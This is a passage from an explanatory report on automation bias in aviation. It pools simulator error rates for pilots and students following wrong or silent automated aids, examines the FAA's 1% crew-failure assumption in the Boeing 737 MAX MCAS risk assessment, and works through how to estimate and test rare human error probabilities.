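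Omission error rates were 41% and 31% in Skitka's two student experiments. A difference of that size would arise by chance about 12% of the time, so the two results are reasonably consistent. The rate was clearly lower, at 5%, in the gauge experiment, where the alert missed most failures.

### What would a new study find?

Each experiment estimates the true error rate for its own task, operators and events. The estimates differ partly by chance and partly because the true rates differ. The variance of the true rates is called the between-study variance, usually written τ². Making an experiment larger reduces the chance variation but does not change τ².

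A confidence interval around an average shows how precisely that average is estimated. A prediction interval is the range expected for the true rate in a new study. It is wider because it also accounts for τ², the variation in true rates between studies.

Analysts usually calculate it on the log-odds scale. If p is the error rate, the odds of an error are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. The scale has no upper or lower limit, and any value on it converts back to an error rate between 0% and 100%.

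Skitka's two experiments are the most comparable omission results with usable counts, because both used the same task and included six events that the automation failed to report. The omission rates were 41% and 31%, or log-odds of −0.38 and −0.81, with standard errors of about 0.23 and 0.14.

The variance of these two log-odds is 0.093. Chance alone would be expected to produce about 0.036, the average of the two squared standard errors. Subtracting that leaves τ² ≈ 0.056 as the estimated variance between the studies' true rates. Taken at face value, this would put about two-thirds of true rates between 30% and 41%.

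The average of the two log-odds is −0.59, equivalent to 36%, and its squared standard error (SE²) is 0.046. The prediction interval is

average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where t allows for the uncertainty in estimating the variance from a few studies. With two studies it is 12.7, so the interval runs from −4.66 to 3.48 on the log-odds scale, or from about 1% to 97%.

Two experiments that differ by only ten percentage points are therefore almost no help in predicting the result of a third, because two results are too few to show how much results vary. If ten experiments had the same average and spread, t would be 2.26 and the interval would run from about 24% to 50%.

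Adding the gauge experiment as a third study raises the estimate of τ² from 0.056 to about 1.6 and widens the interval, which then runs from under 0.1% to over 99%.

The pooled omission rate of 36% doesn't mean much because it averages only two student experiments, both from one laboratory. There are eight results for commission errors, but they vary more. If each counts as one observation, a ninth would be expected to fall between about 6% and 96%.

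### More errors than without the aid, but how many more?

The studies agree much more on the direction of the effect. In eight of nine comparisons, operators whose aid was wrong or silent made more errors than operators without the aid. This count includes the drone experiment once, and it includes the controllers who missed a conflict when their probe was silent. The exception is the comparison for silent alerts in the gauge experiment, where the error rate was 5% with the aid and about 6.5% without it.

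The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because experimenters chose events on which the aid would mislead people, and studies that found no effect may have been harder to publish. The checklist and route comparisons are also small enough to be compatible with no effect.

The effect's apparent size depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. In the first student experiment, the aid raised the omission rate by 38 percentage points and multiplied it by about 14. Wrong icing information raised the stall rate by 59 points but only tripled it, since a rate that starts at 30% can't increase fourteenfold.

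The odds ratio, the odds of an error with the aid divided by the odds without it, avoids that ceiling. For the four commission errors with a baseline, it is about 6 for the route, 8 for the false alarms, 9 for the checklist and 10 for the first life-support experiment. These agree more closely than the error rates, which range from 35% to 75%. The agreement may be partly luck, because one different decision in the route or checklist experiment would change its odds ratio a lot.

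The odds ratio for omission errors is about 23 in the first student experiment and 0.7 in the gauge experiment. An aid seems to have quite a different effect when people have reason to trust it than when it usually gives no warning that something has gone wrong.

Skitka's two experiments also found a similar gap between the two types of error. The same students obeyed false directives more often than they missed unannounced events, by 24 or 25 percentage points in the first experiment and 23 in the second. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since a wrong button press on an unannounced event still counted as noticing it. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared wrong advice with missing advice at the first failure of an aid that had worked repeatedly. That design suits the question better than one with repeated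 failures.

### What could produce the spread?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the task, the interface and accountability as factors that seem to affect the size of automation bias. It is easy to use such a list to explain results after the fact. An explanation based on one of these factors deserves more weight if researchers varied that factor within a single study and kept the rest the same.

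**Whether a failure is the first or a repeat** has the best support of this kind. Students in the second life-support experiment accepted the aid's first wrong diagnosis more often than one that followed an earlier mistake (9 of 44 against 2 of 44). A difference that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. The Airbus pilots also responded differently when the false terrain alarm sounded again. But the pooled data on unexpected events show no such change for events inside the cockpit.

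**Competing work** matters too. The drone pilots in the table missed failures only while inspecting a target, never in simple flight.

The aviation evidence on **time pressure** comes only from comparing studies. Pilots had longer to choose a route than to respond to a fire message, and they made fewer errors, but almost everything else differed too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) varied time pressure directly, among medical experts who used AI advice to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments (7%). The rate was about the same with and without time pressure, though performance suffered more when experts were hurried.

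The 7% can't go in the table, because the 560 assessments include ones where the advice was right. If the advice had been wrong in half of them, the rate when the advice was wrong would be 14%. The finding about time pressure is also only descriptive, and it comes from a task very unlike flying.

The results probably differ partly because the contradicting evidence was easier to see in some cases than in others. Hooey and colleagues found that pilots who received wrong instructions by datalink caught more of the impossible ones than of the merely inappropriate ones. A picture of the route seemed to help pilots catch inappropriate instructions, with misses falling from 86% to 75% (p = 0.057), but not impossible ones, where misses went from 49% to 56%. These figures combine four studies, so they are partly comparisons between studies. Hooey and colleagues add that the two kinds of mistake may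 have differed in how critical they were, but they had too little data to check.

More important events could lead to fewer omission errors but more commission errors. Pilots may watch most closely for dangerous errors, but the same concern could make them obey a fire message more readily. Skitka's reactor scenario supports the increase in commission errors. The evidence for fewer omission errors comes from comparing different events within the crew study, and those events may also have differed in how easy they were to notice.

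No experiment is needed to show that the **scoring rule** matters, because a researcher can score the same responses in two ways, as with the wrong button presses in Skitka's task.

The effect of **who took part** is harder to assess. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave members of the public and cadets at the US Military Academy the same task. On the easier rounds, where participants could see the right answer for themselves, the rate of following incorrect advice was 9.0% for the public (143 cases) and 3.9% for the cadets (20 cases). The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, at 45.1% and 44.4%. Because participants were not randomly assigned to the two groups, age, education or motivation could explain why the cadets followed incorrect advice less often.

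The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) also points to differences between participants as a possible reason for the mixed results. It lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't, although its breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. The bias was weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their real work. The survey suggests that many of the other participants, some of them paid online workers, had little incentive to review the advice carefully.

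That explanation doesn't fit the aviation results, since airline pilots doing work close to their normal job had some of the highest error rates in the table. Giving pilots and students the same failures would show how much expertise matters, but no study here did that.

Commission error rates may differ between studies partly because of **how often the aid was right**. A meta-analysis of dual-task experiments found that for every ten-point increase in the percentage of alerts that were true, people followed about seven percentage points more of the alerts without checking. About 94% of the directives Skitka's students received were right, compared with 56% of the alerts in the gauge experiment. At that rate, her students should have followed messages without checking about 28 points more often than the gauge experiment's participants, and their commission rate was 30 points higher. But two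 experiments can't confirm the pattern, and the meta-analysis figure covers responses to all alerts, including true ones.

### Five research groups, not thirteen replications

Seven of the table's 13 rows for commission and omission errors come from work by Mosier, Skitka or both. They worked together on the 1998 flight study and on the experiment with professional crews, which reused the false fire message. Skitka's student experiments used the same simulated task as one another. Manzey's laboratory supplied two more rows, and the gauge experiment another two. Only the route and conflict-highlighter results come from groups that appear once.

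Studies that share methods are easier to compare, as with Skitka's 41% and 31%. But if the fire message was unusually convincing, or the students' task unusually easy to neglect, any study that reused it would have the same flaw. The agreement between the two experiments that used the fire message is therefore good evidence of how people respond to that message, but weaker evidence of how they respond to false warnings in general.

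The reviews also overlap with the experiments. Wickens and Dixon worked on the drone simulations and the gauge experiment, and wrote the 2007 analysis of how reliable an aid must be to help. The pooled data on unexpected events include the 1998 flights.

### What the published meta-analyses pooled

None of these meta-analyses gives an average probability of error when the aid is wrong. Wickens and Dixon, and later Rein and colleagues, related an aid's reliability to overall performance, combining cases where its advice was right with cases where it was wrong. Hooey and colleagues pooled miss rates, but across many kinds of surprising events.

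A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments tested whether people cope worse with a failure when the automation does more of the work. For each experiment, it ranked the versions of automation from least to most automated, ranked performance from worst to best, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which can run from −1 to +1. With more automation, performance tended to be better while everything worked (an average correlation of +0.51) but worse when the automation failed and people had to take over (−0.34, from nine experiments).

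In that analysis, "breakdown" means the automation stopped and people had to do the task by hand, which is easier to recognize than a wrong diagnosis delivered in the usual way. The method also discards the size of each effect. Versions that didn't differ significantly got tied ranks, so a large difference in a small experiment could count as no difference.

Its most quoted finding is that trouble is most likely when automation chooses actions rather than only analysing information. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90 for experiments that crossed this boundary, but judging by the published table, apparently only two experiments contributed to it, both from Manzey's laboratory. Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment is consistent with the finding, since wrong commands did more harm than wrong status information, but the later icing experiment didn't reproduce that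 difference.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces at all. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that their behaviour emerges from so many interactions that it is essentially unpredictable. Only three of the 18 experiments in the 2014 analysis used experts in a realistic simulation. The pattern seemed to hold for them too, but a difference could easily go undetected in so few experiments.

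Hooey and colleagues take nearly the opposite position about simple events with a clear beginning. They call the responses to these events "human performance primitives that transcend task environments", which would justify pooling them. But in their own data, the miss rate in cruise was more than twice the rate while taxiing. The miss rate therefore evidently depends on the setting, although the tendency to miss unexpected events may well carry over from one task to another.

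## Which error probabilities can be carried over to real operations?

Researchers cannot plant a false fire message on a passenger flight to see how the crew responds, so an analyst who has only a simulator error rate must judge from indirect evidence whether the rate in real operations would be higher or lower.

When automation fails in real operations, people are probably more likely to err than in experiments, because failures are rarer. Students in the second life-support experiment accepted the aid's first wrong diagnosis more readily than a later one. That first failure came after only a short run of correct advice, so years of reliable service could have a larger effect.

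Pilots in a simulator also expect trouble. This should help them notice unannounced failures, which suggests that they would miss more of them on real flights. However, they could be less likely to believe a false fire message on a real flight, because engine fires are common in training but very rare in flight. The experiments did not directly measure either effect.

Real danger could make pilots more careful or less able to think. Telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference in the 1998 study, but accountability is a weak substitute for danger. Barshi, Degani and colleagues argue in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that fear reduced the reasoning ability of a Lion Air crew who crashed in 2018. When the captain called for the memorised steps of a checklist, the first officer did not respond, and he later had trouble finding the checklist. This account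 is a reconstruction from one crew's voice recording, so it suggests that danger can increase errors but cannot show by how much.

Training could change the rate in either direction. Among Skitka's students, it reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Pilots may do better than those in an experiment if they have practised the particular failure, or worse if they have never heard of it. A manufacturer's test pilots probably do better than the average airline crew.

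Experimenters tend to choose failures that are hard to detect, so the error rates they measure are too high for the average failure in service. However, an analyst usually needs the rate for one particular failure, which may be as hard to detect as the experimental one. Simulators can also make a failure easier to recognize than it would be in service, by leaving out the other alarms that would accompany it.

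Nobody knows how these influences combine, so no general multiplier converts a simulator rate into a service rate.

### What incident reports leave out

Pilots report errors on real flights, but these reports can't be used to calculate the probability that a pilot will follow a wrong cue. That calculation must also count the wrong cues that pilots rejected, and few pilots would file a report about a cue they rejected.

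Let p be the share of wrong cues that pilots obey, a the chance that they report obeying one, and b the chance that they report rejecting one. The share of reports that describe an error is then

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

If pilots obeyed 5% of wrong cues, and reported half of those cases but only 2% of the cases in which they rejected the cue, about 57% of the reports would describe an error. That is more than eleven times the true rate. Reports can also understate omission errors, because a pilot who never notices a wrong altitude can't report missing it.

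Reports are more useful for studying what happens after an error. *Predicting Pilot Error in NextGen* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues) describes an analysis of 38 reports in which pilots recovered from mistakes. In about 75% of them, the pilots went straight to the state they wanted instead of first undoing the mistaken action.

Flight recorders could provide a better denominator. If an airline could find every false warning in its recordings and see how each crew responded, it would also count the crews who rejected the warning and did not report it. But if a false warning occurs only once in a million flights, even a large airline would need years to collect a handful of cases.

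### The pilot response that Boeing assumed

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). It moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. A single faulty sensor could activate it. If the pilot trimmed the nose back up and the false reading continued, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

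The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed this hazard. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing made four assumptions, consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA):

- Pilots would readily recognize an unintended input and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
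- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls, for example by retrimming.
- Pilots would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing therefore classified unintended activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

Boeing also had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator, but the test moved the tail without simulating the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the control column get heavier. They did not get the stall warning that shakes the column, or the alerts that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides.

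Crews met the full combination on three known flights. On the first, a Lion Air crew countered several activations before the captain realised that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. He cut the electrical power to the trim, restored it, and cut it again when the problem returned. The crew then landed safely using manual trim.

On the same aircraft's next flight, in October 2018, another crew countered more than 20 MCAS activations but did not fully counter the last few. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew cut power to the electric trim after the second activation, but the aircraft was already out of trim. They apparently restored the power later, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

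None of the three crews carried out the runaway-trim procedure at the first activation. Barshi and colleagues identify one reason the problem was hard to diagnose. Pulling back on the control column normally stops the electric trim from pushing the nose down, but MCAS disabled that protection, so the trim could keep moving even when pilots pulled back.

Three failures in three encounters would give a 95% interval of 29% to 100%, but this count has the same weakness as incident reports. Investigators learned of these flights because two of them crashed. The captain who landed safely told an engineer about the disagreement alerts and a warning light, but the NTSB's list of what he reported doesn't include the nose-down trim. Other successful recoveries could also have drawn little attention.

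### One crew in a hundred

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued a directive telling crews how to respond to the malfunction, then estimated the remaining risk. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA assumed 1% of crews would fail to comply successfully. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) quotes a congressman describing the same assumption as 99 crews in 100 being able to react successfully within ten seconds.

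The FAA forecast 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. If the FAA calculated the crashes by multiplying the expected number of malfunctions by a 1% crew failure rate and nothing else, it must have expected about 1,540 malfunctions. A 10% failure rate would then have given 154 crashes.

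The Columbian also reports that the FAA must at least issue a directive when the forecast exceeds 0.02 crashes. With 1,540 malfunctions, the forecast would have stayed below that level only if crews failed less than once in 77,000 encounters, so any realistic error rate would have required action.

The 1% failure rate mattered more for the decision to let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Over a fleet life of 30 to 40 years, 15.4 crashes is one every two or three years on average. At a failure rate of 10%, there would be one every two or three months. The fleet was smaller at first, so the risk in the first months would have been lower than these averages.

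The Ethiopian crew flew after the directive and supposedly knew about MCAS. The captain first trimmed against it about 12 seconds after it activated, and the crew cut power to the electric trim only after the second activation. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* also covers an earlier "catastrophic" ten-second test scenario involving a Boeing test pilot.

Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian that for a different analysis he had asked several FAA pilots how often crews would respond wrongly to a particular failure. Their estimates varied enormously, and he settled on 1 in 100 based on those estimates and his own experience. That may have been the best available guess, but it appears in the risk calculation in the same form as a measured rate.

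### How regulators responded

In September 2019, the NTSB recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure if they assume pilots will respond to it immediately and correctly. The requirement would apply to the MAX and all other US-certified transport aircraft. The NTSB also asked the FAA to develop "robust tools and methods" for validating assumptions about how pilots recognize and respond to failures, and then to write their use into its regulations and guidance.

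The NTSB did not specify an acceptable error rate or a number of crews to test. HeraldNet's *Safety board* reported a suggestion that the tests include regular airline pilots as well as highly experienced test pilots. A joint FAA and industry study had already found in 2002 that no methods were available to evaluate the probability of human error with a particular system design.

Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on December 27, 2020, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. In July 2021, the FAA told the NTSB that it was forming an internal group to coordinate its work on human factors, including the recommendations on validating pilot responses.

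A year later, the method behind the MAX forecast still had no mechanism for properly assessing crew reliability, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). The National Academies recommended that the FAA start within 18 months to measure crew performance in a wide range of situations and maintain the results as a data set.

An undated draft revision of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* recommends repeating uncertain calculations with high and low values, particularly for human reliability. It gives preference to operating or test data, but allows informed engineering judgment when neither data nor analysis is available.

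Confusing alerts were already a concern in Europe before the MAX crashes. After an Air France Airbus crashed in the Atlantic in 2009, French investigators recommended that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) study a dedicated warning to help crews understand what had gone wrong. The recommendation had been closed by February 2019, with EASA's response rated "partially adequate".

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions automation bias by name. It requires high-risk AI systems to let the people overseeing them stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system's output. Most of the Act does not apply directly to certified aviation products, but EU aviation rules must take its requirements for high-risk systems into account. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The Act's oversight requirement sets no maximum error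 rate, so a developer could meet it without measuring how often pilots follow wrong advice.

### Methods that already use such data

Analysts can use experimental results in human reliability methods. According to the National Academies, most of these methods divide a job into simple tasks and assign each a basic error probability, often from simulator data. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities for influences such as stress, fatigue and training, and combines them.

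The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's IDHEAS-ECA is one such method. It covers five functions, including detection and decision-making, and adjusts for up to 20 influences. It draws on Xing and colleagues' data collection, which combines nuclear simulator results with operating data from other industries and academic experiments. Kirwan and Gibson's CARA adapts an older method to air traffic controllers. The simulator counts in the earlier sections could supply basic probabilities for methods like these, provided the analyst keeps commission errors, omission errors and ordinary misses separate.

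The error probabilities in *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents* rest on weak data. Jafarli and Al-Douri applied a method called Phoenix to the Ethiopian crash and calculated that stress and poor attention raised the probability of operating the control column incorrectly from 0.00029 to 0.0008. Both numbers come from values in an existing model, not from trials in which pilots faced an MCAS malfunction, and one crash can't show whether 0.0008 is right or ten times too low.

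This lack of testing is common. Wickens and colleagues reviewed 17 efforts to model pilot error and found that only nine included data for checking the model, and none of those nine made a true quantitative comparison. One reason is that pilots make few errors, so researchers struggle to collect enough of them to test a prediction.

### A worked example

Suppose a cockpit aid wrongly reports a serious engine fault and tells the crew to shut the engine down, while the other instruments show a healthy engine. The crew has never seen this aid make a mistake. Assume that the false message appears once in a million flights, that the fleet will make 40 million flights, and that one needless shutdown in 1,000 leads to a crash. Crews will then meet the false message 40 times. These three inputs are invented, but the low, middle and high error probabilities below come from the experiments.

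| Probability of obeying | Where it comes from | Needless shutdowns | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | The FAA's assumption about crew failures on the MAX | 0.4 | 0.0004 |
| 20% (low) | Students, second life-support experiment | 8 | 0.008 |
| 43% (middle) | Students, first life-support experiment | 17 | 0.017 |
| 92% (high) | Airline crews, false fire message | 37 | 0.037 |
| 100% | Every crew obeys | 40 | 0.040 |

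The forecast crosses the FAA's reported threshold of 0.02 crashes when half of the crews obey. Of the low, middle and high estimates, only the high one would therefore require a directive.

Which of the three estimates is most relevant depends on what the false message reports. If it reports a fire, the result from airline crews is the closest match. Its interval of 73% to 99% gives a forecast of 0.029 to 0.040 crashes, all above the threshold. If the message reports a less alarming fault that nobody has tested on pilots, the analyst has little reason to prefer the high estimate and should show the whole range of estimates.

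The 92% rate is already for two-person crews, so the analyst should not lower it to account for a second pilot. The student rates are for individuals, but the evidence on pairs doesn't justify squaring them to estimate a two-person rate.

The chance of a crash after a needless shutdown could affect the result more than the crew's error rate does. The low and high error probabilities differ by a factor of less than five, but if one needless shutdown in 100 led to a crash instead of one in 1,000, every result would be ten times as high. Even the low estimate would then be four times the threshold.

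### When to use 1.0, a range or a new simulation

An analyst can start by assuming a conditional error probability of 1.0, meaning that every crew will err. If the risk is acceptable even then, the analyst doesn't need to estimate how pilots will behave. The value 1.0 is also right when the crew can't tell that the aid is wrong or has no time to act.

An error probability of 1.0 is usually too high as a best estimate. The FAA's handbook warns against deliberately conservative values because exaggerating one risk can divert resources from more serious ones. If 1.0 makes the risk unacceptable, the analyst should try a range of values from the most similar experiments, keeping the other inputs at their best estimates. The range is good enough if every value in it leads to the same decision.

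A new simulation is worth running when different error probabilities within the range would lead to different decisions, or when the failure differs too much from anything researchers have tested. The simulation should reproduce the cause of the failure and all the alerts that follow, and use ordinary airline crews who encounter the failure once, without warning.

A small simulation is sometimes enough. In the worked example, the analyst needs to know whether fewer than half of crews obey. If four of 20 crews obeyed, the 95% interval would be 6% to 44%, which is entirely below half and so answers the question for the simulator. But if the true rate were 43%, it would typically take more than 200 crews to distinguish it from 50%.

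### Supporting a claim below 1%

Showing that an error is rare takes many trials. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. About 300 trials without an error are therefore enough to put the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate below 1%.

This is a one-sided bound, which covers only the possibility that the true rate is higher than claimed. The two-sided intervals used for the experiments would require 368 error-free trials. If one crew made an error, the one-sided bound would require 473 trials in total.

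Wickens and colleagues note that a well-designed simulation may include only eight to ten pilots, too few to show how pilots respond to rare events. Ten error-free trials give an upper bound of 26% on the error rate. For a condition that has never occurred, the FAA's handbook suggests estimating the rate as 0.693 divided by the exposure. For ten trials, that gives about 7%, but this is a central estimate, so the true rate could be higher.

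Even 300 trials could fail to confirm a good design. If its true error rate is 0.5%, the chance of no errors in 299 trials is only about 22%.

Testing each person several times would reduce the number of participants but not the number of trials. If responses clustered as strongly as they did among Skitka's students, about 110 people would each have to face six failures, for a total of 660 trials, to provide as much information as 299 independent trials. Only each person's first trial would test a first failure. To test first failures in two-person crews, a manufacturer would need about 300 crews, or 600 pilots, and the resulting bound would still apply only to the simulator.
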